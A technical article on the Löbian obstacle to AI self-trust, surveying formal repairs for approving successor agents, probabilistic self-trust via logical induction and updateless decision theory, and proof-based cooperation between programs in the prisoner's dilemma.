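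The repairs so far handle the paradox differently. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain, each theory has the reflection principle for the next, so every agent can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, and all of them wait. They have all proved something false, which is possible because their theories are unsound. In Fallenstein's sound chain, each agent knows only that the next theory is consistent. A consistent theory can still prove falsely that an event will eventually happen, because no single moment would refute the claim. With parametric polymorphism, the agent has to prove that the button will get pressed within κ steps, which it can't do if it waits, since κ might be 0.

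### Assertible instead of true

Mathematician Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* changes what an agent concludes from the existence of a proof. If an agent and its assistant both prove theorems in the same theory T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A, the agent can't infer A from the report. It has to check every line of the proof, although it already knows how the check will turn out.

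Weaver adds the predicate "is assertible" to the theory, where "P is assertible" means that P has a perfect rational justification. The theory allows the inference from P to "P is assertible" but not the reverse, and it doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. It can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The proof shows that the axioms are assertible and that each rule preserves assertibility, then uses induction on the lines of a proof.

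A version of the liar paradox shows why the theory can't allow the step from "A is assertible" back to A. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L held, it would also be assertible, which contradicts L, so the theory proves that L is false. If the theory also allowed the step from "L is assertible" to L, it could prove that L is not assertible. That is L itself, so the theory would contradict itself. Weaver proved that without this step, a theory that starts from sound arithmetic never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or even that such a sentence is assertible.

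The agent then gets a new rule under which "A is assertible" justifies any action that A would justify. This solves the problem with the assistant. Handing over decisions is harder, and one of Weaver's suggestions is to avoid it by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act on them.

For a successor that does act, Weaver introduces an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The first agent acts if it proves that the action makes G assertible with κ₁ layers of assertibility, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that…". The second agent needs only κ₂ layers. When the first agent relies on the second agent's proof, it adds one layer, which gives exactly κ₁. All the agents use the same theory. The constants can't all be ordinary natural numbers, because those can't descend forever, and Weaver admits that the system is nonstandard.

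An agent that follows this rule never proves that G will happen. The rule allows each agent to do nothing but activate the next one, so Weaver's agents can procrastinate too. They can approve a slightly stronger successor, one that takes the theory's consistency as an axiom, because the theory proves that its own consistency is assertible.

### Dropping a condition of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem needs the third provability condition, □P → □□P. For knowledge, this means that if an agent knows P, it knows that it knows P. Ahrenbach proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that drop this condition. In both, whatever an agent knows is true and its beliefs are consistent. In one, an agent believes P only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows P, while in the other its knowledge must not rule this out. Ahrenbach gives a counterexample to Löb's theorem for belief and concludes that the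 logics are safe for agents that can think about self-referential sentences.

They aren't. Let KP mean "the agent knows P", and let ψ be a sentence equivalent to Kψ → P, as in the proof of Löb's theorem.

1. Kψ → ψ. Whatever the agent knows is true.
2. Kψ → P. If the agent knows ψ, then ψ is true, so Kψ → P holds, and P follows.
3. ψ. Line 2 is equivalent to ψ.
4. Kψ. In these logics, agents know every theorem.
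5. P. Lines 2 and 4.

P could be any sentence, so the agent knows everything, as it does in the standard logic that Ahrenbach set out to replace. Philosophers call this argument the knower paradox, and it doesn't use the third condition. Ahrenbach's counterexample doesn't include a sentence like ψ. An agent that acts on proofs in arithmetic couldn't drop the third condition anyway, because the condition is a theorem about what T proves.

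### Reflection in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They used two copies of the logic, an outer one for proving theorems and an inner one that those theorems were about. In the outer logic, they assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinity so large that the sets below it satisfy the axioms of set theory. This let them construct a model of the inner logic. They already had a theorem that anything the inner logic proves is true in every model. Their program takes a sentence and proves that it means the same thing in this model as in the outer logic. So if the inner logic proves the sentence, the sentence is true.

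The inner logic can't use the assumption about the cardinal. For the inner logic to assume one such cardinal, the outer logic has to assume two, one larger than the other, and so on. This is another descending chain, and it runs out for the same reason. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore implemented model polymorphism, a relative of parametric polymorphism that replaces the fixed number of cardinals with a variable t.

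Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t nested cardinals of the right kind. The system installs v only if it has a proof that C(t) → Safe(t, v) for every t. Their program proves that if such a proof exists, then C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v) for every t. So if there are t + 1 such cardinals, every version the system can install is safe for t updates, and the system itself is safe for t + 1 updates. Each update uses up one cardinal, but the new version can apply the same rule to its own successor.

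The remaining assumption is that C(t) holds for every t. It would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity whose existence set theorists often assume but can't prove in ZFC. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reported that the project ran into difficulties that weren't obvious from the theory, mostly because of how HOL handles types. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to build toy models of agents in HOL next.

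### Proofs that arrive with each successor

In the chocolate puzzle, Bot couldn't approve its own copy because it had to prove that every possible chain of successors would accept chocolate. *Working through a small tiling result* changes the definition of "good". A program X is now good′ if it accepts chocolate and if, for every successor Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good′:

good′(X) ↔ X accepts chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □good′(Y).

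The new definition requires a proof that each accepted successor is good, where the old one required that the successor be good. The definition of good′ refers to good′ itself, but only inside the provability box, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a predicate exists. Löb's theorem makes all predicates that fit the definition provably equivalent. For that reason, a commenter withdrew the objection that there might be many such predicates and that programs using different ones would not trust each other.

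The repaired program, Bot′, always accepts chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves good′(Y). Its decision about its own copy goes as follows.

1. Bot′ accepts chocolate, so good′(Bot′) amounts to the claim that whenever Bot′ accepts Y, □good′(Y) holds.
2. Bot′ accepts Y exactly when □good′(Y). The claim is therefore that □good′(Y) → □good′(Y) for every Y.
3. This is trivially true. T proves it, so Bot′ accepts its copy.

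For N, the program that refuses chocolate, T now has to prove only □(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), not its own consistency.

Bot′ accepts copies of itself, every successor that Bot accepted, and Bot too. If T is sound, a good′ program is also good in the old sense. Each successor in a chain comes with a proof that it is good′, and soundness makes that proof correct, so the same argument applies to the next successor. A person who believes that T is sound can therefore conclude that Bot′ and all its successors will always accept chocolate, although Bot′ itself never proves this.

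Payor thinks the original Bot failed because it needed one proof of a fixed length to cover all future proofs, however long. Bot′ only needs to prove that a proof will exist whenever a new successor appears. Payor credits the idea to a commenter called Giles, who had suggested it 13 years earlier.

Bot′ still refuses some successors it should accept. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y if T proves that there is a proof that Y is good′. If T is sound, this program is as safe as Bot′. But to accept it, Bot′ would have to prove □□good′(Y) → □good′(Y) for every Y. For N, this formula becomes □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), which is the reflection principle for the sentence □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, T could prove it only if T also proved □(0 = 1), and a sound theory doesn't. For a similar reason, Bot′ refuses a successor that looks for proofs in T plus the axiom that T is consistent. Payor calls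 the repair "quite brittle", because it works by adding a box just before another search for proofs.

The repair also works only for goals that have to hold at every step. Suppose the goal is to press a button eventually, and a program counts as good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that T proves is good. A program that always hands over to a copy of itself is then good exactly when T proves that it is good. The claim that it is good is therefore the kind of sentence Henkin asked about, and by Löb's theorem T proves it, even though the program never presses the button.

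### Comparing the repairs

The table leaves out Ahrenbach's logics because an agent using them can prove anything, and so will approve any successor. A "slightly" stronger successor reasons in its parent's theory plus the axiom that the parent's theory is consistent.

| Repair | Unlimited generations? | Equally strong successor? | Stronger successor? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite descending chain | No | No | No | The last agent can't approve another like itself |
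| Endless chain with reflection | Yes | Almost | No | The theories prove falsehoods, and agents can procrastinate |
| Endless chain with consistency | Yes | Almost | No | Limited to goals whose failure would show at a definite time |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Slightly | The agent's guarantee lasts κ steps, and κ may be 0 |
| Assertibility | Yes | Yes | Slightly | The agent never proves that it will reach its goal, and can procrastinate |
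| Model polymorphism in HOL | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Needs an unproved assumption about large cardinals |
| Proofs that arrive with each successor | Yes | Yes | No | The agent doesn't prove that the later proofs are right |

Strength here means only what a theory can prove. Under any of these repairs, a successor can be much faster than its parent or much better at finding proofs, so the cake-baking robot could get its new sorting routine. None of them lets an agent approve a successor that has adopted a substantially new axiom, such as one stating that there is an infinity larger than any the agent's own theory can prove exists. Mathematicians accept such axioms because of experience and plausibility, which an agent that acts only on proofs can't consider.

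## Self-trust by probability instead of proof

An agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences could take experience and plausibility into account. It could also approve a successor whose judgements are very likely to be right, without first proving them right. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for this kind of reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds a new set of tiling theorems on that observation.

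### Where Löb's proof breaks down

Löb's proof relies on three conditions, and two of them carry over easily from proof to probability. If an agent proves P, it can also prove that it gives P a probability arbitrarily close to 1. If it is nearly certain of P → Q and of P, it is nearly certain of Q, and its doubt about Q is at most the sum of its doubts about the other two. The third condition is that if P has a proof, there is a proof that it has one. The matching condition for probability would be that if an agent gives P a probability of at least 90%, it is certain that it does.

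Exact self-knowledge of this kind leads to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves this for probability 1, using a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1".

1. Suppose λ has probability 1. By exact self-knowledge, the agent is certain that λ has probability 1.
2. The agent is also certain that if λ has probability 1, then λ is false. So it is certain that λ is false.
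3. No agent with consistent probabilities is certain of both λ and its negation. So λ does not have probability 1.
4. Line 3 is equivalent to λ. The agent has now proved λ, so λ has probability 1, which contradicts line 3.

The agent can avoid the contradiction by leaving a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. For example, if it gives P a probability of at least 90%, it can be as good as certain that it gives P at least 89.9%, or at least 89.999%.

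Löb's proof fails because of this margin. Let ψ be equivalent to "if ψ has a probability of at least 90%, then P". With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the proof establishes only "if ψ has a probability of at least 90.1%, then P". The original proof could infer ψ at this point, but here ψ requires the same statement for 90%, which doesn't follow from the one for 90.1%.

A simple counterexample shows that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities. The agent can refute 0 = 1. If it knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 10%. It can then prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would turn this into a proof of 0 = 1. The same argument doesn't work for provability in the theory T, because refuting 0 = 1 doesn't rule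 out that T also proves it.

The failure of Löb's theorem removes an objection to self-trust but doesn't give an agent a reason to trust itself. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong didn't prove a tiling result. Such a result needs probabilities that can refer to themselves without contradiction, preferably ones that a computer can calculate. It also needs a proof that an agent using them has no reason to change how it decides.

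### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Armstrong was working from an idea of Paul Christiano's, which Christiano developed with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász at a MIRI workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents it as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. The group found that such a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities of its sentences. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, then the sentence "the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

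Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." An agent that knows its exact probability for the statement can see that it is true if that probability is 29%, or false if it is 30%. Under Christiano's scheme, the agent gives the statement 30%. It is certain that its own probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that it is below 30%. One of the paper's authors considered this a modest limitation, since programmers also avoid testing whether two decimals are exactly equal.

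Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. The group had used a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable probabilities exist, but the theorem gives no way to compute them, and nobody had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use them.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described an agent whose probabilities meet all the group's conditions but which still makes a bad decision. Let G be equivalent to "G has a probability below 10%", so that G gets 10%. The agent can take $5, or take a bet that pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. The bet is worth $9 on average. But if the agent is already certain that it will take the $5, then taking the bet has practically zero probability, and the conditions barely limit the probability it gives G in the case where it takes the bet. If that probability is above 50%, the bet seems worth less than $5, so the agent takes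 the $5, just as it expected. Any agent that compares actions by asking what would probably follow if it took them has this problem, which came up again in later work on tiling.

Jessica Taylor, Fallenstein and Christiano developed a related tool, the reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer in general. A reflective oracle takes a program that makes random choices and reports whether it outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. With such an oracle, an agent can calculate expected utilities in a world that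 contains itself and other agents like it.

A parent with a reflective oracle could also look up what its successor would do in any situation. That makes trust easy, but it violates the Vingean principle, which rules out relying on such predictions. And no physical computer could implement such an oracle.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Ordinary probability theory also assumes too much knowledge. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) considers coherent probabilities, which respect every logical relation between sentences and give probability 1 to everything that a theory such as PA proves. PA can prove the output of any computation that eventually stops, so an agent with coherent probabilities is already certain of the googolth digit of π and of whatever its successor will compute.

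Many probabilities of this kind are also impossible to compute. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine a standard framework in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could define them, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The most natural way to weaken the framework is to replace truth with provability. Arithmetic can define the resulting probabilities, but no program can compute them.

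Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, solved this problem by not requiring probabilities to be coherent at any particular moment. Their algorithm, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a language such as PA's, including sentences about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. It works like a stock market in which each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents amounts to a probability of 70%. The traders are all the programs that can calculate their trades reasonably quickly. As they trade, a theorem prover settles more and more sentences. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

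Suppose shares in sentences of the form "this digit of π is a 7" keep selling for 20 cents, for a long series of digits that take too long to compute in advance. A trader who sells all these shares will make money as the digits are computed, because only about a tenth of them will be 7s. Since no trader can do this forever, the price has to move to about 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

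The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability also involves betting. If an agent breaks them, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and is sure to lose money on. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the agent. That assumption is hard to make sense of when both are still working out the consequences of what they know, because some conclusions are harder to reach than others. Logical induction requires only that nobody can exploit the agent easily.

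Logical inductors also trust their future selves. A logical inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its giving that sentence 80% at some later date, approaches 80% the longer it runs. This is roughly because a trader could buy now and sell later if the market's prices were predictably about to rise. The inductor doesn't need to know what its later probabilities will be, so this trust satisfies the Vingean principle. But it covers only beliefs, and a tiling result has to cover decisions.

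Sam Eisenstat proved a limited result about an agent that chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, forever, and whose utility depends only on the resulting sequence. Each turn, the agent picks the action with the higher expected utility according to a logical inductor. For any fast algorithm B and any fixed number n, the agent's expected gain from letting B choose its next n actions falls to zero or below as time goes on. This holds even after rescaling utility to allow for later actions mattering less and less.

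The theorem assumes that the agent expects to do as well by "whatever I choose" as by the particular action it ranks highest. This assumption fails if the environment simulates the agent and punishes whichever action it takes. The agent might then learn to expect nothing from "whatever I choose", while still expecting half the maximum from each of actions 0 and 1.

Extending the result has proved difficult. The proof works only if the agent can calculate B's actions in advance, so B can't respond to its surroundings or to the agent's own probabilities. That excludes any successor as capable as the agent, which is the case that matters most. The fixed number of turns is also hard to remove, because the proof builds trust one turn at a time and each extra turn requires more of the agent's estimates to have settled. The agent can be sure that a long plan would work if completed, yet not start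 it because it doubts it would carry on to the end. It also gets no feedback on actions it never takes, so it may never correct a mistaken view of what would happen if it rewrote its code.

### Agents with nothing to gain from rewriting themselves

Demski and colleagues returned to ordinary expected utility and asked which decision theories tile. They say one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They presented their theorems as preliminary sketches. All of the theorems are about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009.

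A puzzle called counterfactual mugging explains the choice. A being that predicts people perfectly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so under most decision theories it would refuse. Before the flip, though, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. An agent using one of these theories would therefore want to rewrite itself before the flip, so the theory doesn't tile. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays without rewriting itself.

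UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation. UDT 1.0 chooses only an action for the observation the agent actually faces, but it still evaluates that action from the agent's point of view before the observation.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that has the same outward behaviour but never modifies the agent. For example, if π has a robot rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, eff(π) has it pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have acted. Under Policy Fairness, two policies with the same eff have the same expected utility. The theorem needs some assumption of this kind because an environment could otherwise punish agents just for leaving their code alone.

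1. Take any self-modifying policy π. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, there is nothing left to remove, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
2. Therefore π and eff(π) have the same eff, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
3. UDT 1.1 could choose eff(π) instead of π. So it never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy to every policy without self-modification.

Demski and colleagues found this "not very satisfying". The agent chooses all its actions in one calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. The approach is also unrealistic, since a powerful agent can't work out its response to every possible observation in advance and has to do some new thinking after it observes something.

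An agent using UDT 1.0 does think again at each decision, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, red is the better choice now. An agent stuck choosing red would gain by rewriting itself to use UDT 1.1.

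The second theorem excludes such cases by adding an assumption, Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions must seem at least as good as the agent's own action in the same situation. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly preferred a self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, the agent's policy and its eff are equally good overall. By Policy Coordination, the corresponding action without self-modification must then seem at least as good, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues weren't happy with this proof either. The theorem was supposed to explain how an agent could come to trust itself, but the agent does so only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it considers its own decisions good.

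Their third theorem replaces both assumptions with five narrower ones. One of these, Limited Self-Modification, is that an action can change only one of the agent's other responses and cannot force a further self-modification. The other four appear in the argument below, which is about an agent that could modify itself in the morning so that it will sell some shares in the evening.

1. Rewiring itself to sell is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and selling anyway. This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
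2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of a morning action and an evening action, where the morning action leaves the code alone.
3. The agent expects at least as much from the best morning action followed by "whichever evening action belongs to the best pair", even if it doesn't know which action that is. This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. It is certain that this evening action is the one that UDT 1.0 will rank highest in the evening. This is Action Coordination.
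5. It is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the evening. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure. So it can expect at least as much from the best morning action that leaves its code alone as from the rewiring.

This argument comes much closer to satisfying the Vingean principle, because the agent knows how it will decide without knowing what it will decide. Most of the difficulty is now in line 3. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent also needs to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's scheme could make that consistent, but it wouldn't make it computable. None of the three theorems rules out the agent being indifferent between rewriting itself and leaving its code alone, in which case it might do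 either.

*Understanding Trust* puts self-modifying actions in a separate class, with effects that are known and certain. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication and Trust* (2025), relaxes this by allowing that any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's later computation, at least as far as the agent can tell. Demski considers the result an incremental improvement and, in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), traces it to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that different instances of a UDT agent could communicate with each other.

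A more realistic theorem would have to combine UDT with something like logical induction. This is difficult because UDT acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, since it has done little computation by then. Demski and Martín Soto found extra conditions under which a version of UDT can use a logical inductor. Demski and colleagues describe that version as not very good, and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem. Demski's *coherent care* (2026) lists the need for a prior, a starting set of probabilities, as a real drawback of UDT, since it is unclear what a real agent's prior would be or which mathematical truths it should already include.

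### Reasons to trust a probability

When Demski was looking for collaborators on this work, a commenter asked how much the Löbian obstacle mattered. Demski replied that the Löbian approach was no longer interesting, because probabilistic results seemed likely to be strong enough and their solutions looked much less suspicious. Demski also thinks an agent is better described as maximising expected value than as proving that every action is safe. Demski would instead have the designer prove safety properties of the whole system, prove under reasonable assumptions that those properties tile, and check what happens when the assumptions are only roughly true. Demski added that reasoning like Löb's might still be important for cooperation between agents.

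The case for describing the agent differently seems stronger than the claim about suspicious solutions. Few real decisions come with a proof that they will turn out well, so a theory of agents that need such a proof leaves out most of what agents do. But the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax is also suspicious, because it gives the agent much of the self-trust the theorem was meant to explain.

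Payor raised a more basic difficulty in a discussion of *Working through a small tiling result*. A commenter had suggested letting each program accept a successor that carries a small risk, as long as the risks shrink fast enough. If the first successor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the next 1 in 2,000, the next 1 in 4,000 and so on, the total risk stays below 1 in 500 however long the chain is. Payor agreed that a realistic system might need something like this, but asked what reason anyone would have to trust the probabilities on questions of safety. A figure of 1 in 1,000 is useful only if the method that produced it is reliable on such questions.

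Payor considered logical induction the best available answer, but an incomplete one. It guarantees a limit on the errors a trader could exploit over the infinite future, but doesn't determine when they happen. An early mistake in predicting digits of π does very little harm, but one in deciding to replace an AI's code might be permanent. Payor also expects that whatever works with probabilities can be made to work in logic too, once researchers find some missing pieces.

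The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has suggested another way for a system to trust itself. Its 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is about heuristic arguments, which support a mathematical estimate without proving it. For example, about one in every ln n numbers near n is prime. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about one in every (ln n)² numbers near n, and there would be infinitely many such pairs. A heuristic estimator would take such arguments and return a best guess, then revise it if a new argument showed that the two events were not independent.

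The Alignment Research Center suggested that such an estimator might be able to trust itself where a proof system can't. It would need to treat its own later estimates as good guesses, but it wouldn't have to assert that they are all correct. The arguments behind each estimate would also be open to inspection, which would partly answer Payor's question. The paper left open the problem of finding a general estimator of this kind.

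## Agents that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem stops an agent from approving its successor, but it can help two agents work together.

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So two self-interested players who meet only once will both defect, although each would have scored higher if both had cooperated.

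The game changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz later pointed out that if both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another. But because the code must match exactly, an extra space in one copy makes both copies defect.

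### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had programs search for a proof instead of comparing code. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

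Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each is looking for a proof about the other, and it would be consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. The following version of the argument works even if their source code is in different programming languages. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". Each line is a theorem of PA.

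1. □B → A, and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate gives a proof that each one does.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). Lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. Löb's theorem, applied to line 4.

Since PA proves line 5, each program eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

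Line 4 is an instance of the reflection principle. PA can prove it from the programs' code, without assuming that PA is sound, because finding a proof of cooperation causes the programs to cooperate. A parent couldn't prove the instance it needed about its successor, because a proof that an action leads to G doesn't cause the action to lead to G.

The same argument can also produce mutual defection. If two programs each defect when they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, both will defect. The outcome depends on which action the programmer made conditional on a proof.

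FairBots can cooperate even if they use incompatible theories. One might search for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both theories contain PA, which is enough for the argument.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it an extra point. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It looks for the second proof in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because with PA alone it would not cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

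### Proofs of limited length

FairBot might search forever if there is no proof to find. Critch (2016) limited it to proofs of at most k symbols and had it defect if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Critch showed that two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each has to prove something about the other's search, which is about its own search, and so on, and a short proof can't contain an endless chain.

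The argument uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a sentence about the number k, and let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k symbols. If T proves the general statement that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k above some threshold, then T also proves that p(k) holds for every k above some possibly higher threshold.

Let p(k) be "two FairBots with limit k cooperate with each other". The general statement follows from their code, so the theorem gives a proof that they cooperate for every large enough k. Applying this result to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k to the proof. The proof therefore grows very slowly with k, while the limit is k itself. Above some value of k, the proof fits within the limit, and both programs find it.

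The theorem requires that if P has a short proof in T, there must also be a proof in T that this short proof exists, and it must not be much longer. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how large k has to be for a specific proof system. A solution would also have to establish one of the technical conditions in Critch's theorem for that system and use a repaired version of the argument for cooperation.

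*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions, and proves the results of many such games in Lean. It also solves the open problem of what happens when FairBot plays the program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, with the same limit k for both.

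1. The theory treats the two actions alike. Swapping their names throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. The same swap turns each of the two programs into the other. So whatever FairBot does in this game, its opponent does the opposite.
3. One of them must therefore cooperate while the other defects. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot is the one that defects.

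Some other games remain unresolved. PrudentBot could use a stronger theory to prove that another program's search fails, but this doesn't help when the proof is too long. A program with limit k may need more than k symbols to prove that a search with the same limit fails. The answer depends on an open question about the length of the shortest proof that T contains no contradiction of a given length.

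### Payor's lemma

Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma states that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains the lemma with a group of agents, where x is "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that everyone cooperates if there is a proof that they will. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates whenever there is a proof that the group is trustworthy. The lemma's proof is short, and every line is a theorem of T.

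1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, then anything implies x.
2. □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1 by the first two provability conditions.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. Lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). The first condition, on line 4.
6. x. Lines 3 and 5.

In Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, each agent in a group cooperates if it finds a proof that the group is trustworthy, meaning that everyone will cooperate if it is provable that they will. Together, the agents' rules satisfy the premise of Payor's lemma, which implies that everyone cooperates. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. Payor's proof doesn't need a separate self-referential sentence, because the agents' rules supply the self-reference. It also doesn't need the third provability condition, which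 says that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.

Payor found Löb's theorem unsatisfying as an account of how the players choose. FairBot cooperates when it can prove that the other player will cooperate. Payor wanted an agent that cooperates when it can prove that the others would cooperate if it did, which is closer to considering an action's consequences.

Demski hopes Payor's lemma will work better than Löb's theorem under uncertainty. *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains that cooperation through Löb's theorem is fragile because it can depend on exactly which theory each agent uses. The difference between the theories shouldn't matter much to an agent that is nearly certain both are sound.

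Unlike Löb's theorem, the lemma carries over to probability, at least for an agent that can prove its own probabilities are coherent. If □ means "has a probability of at least 90%", line 2 still holds because a sentence can't be more probable than one it implies. Line 5 holds because the agent is nearly certain of whatever it can prove.

But the agents' strategy doesn't carry over easily to the probabilistic case. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it is at least 90% sure that □x → x, and it plays against DefectBot. It can prove that they won't both cooperate, so it gives x a very low probability, and it can prove that it does so. This makes □x false and □x → x true, so the agent cooperates with a program that is certain to defect. An agent that uses proofs avoids this mistake because T can't prove that a false sentence has no proof. Demski has not yet found a general decision procedure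 for the probabilistic case. For agents that use proofs, Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so the two approaches are closely related.

### Running the other program

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is for each program to cooperate immediately with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise to simulate its opponent and copy its move. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 programs on average. Because the last program cooperates, all the others do too, including both players. The drawback is that DefectBot can exploit this program 5% of the time.

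A simulating program can also cooperate with FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines such combinations. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so does the simulating program, whether it copies FairBot or skips the simulation. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

Simulation works on any program that runs fast enough, even if its code is too complicated to prove anything about. Searching for proofs is much slower, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues had to prove what their programs would do because running the searches was impractical. Barasz and colleagues could compute the results of their games, but only for programs defined entirely by formulas of provability logic.

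Neither method did well in a 2013 tournament that allowed arbitrary programs. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

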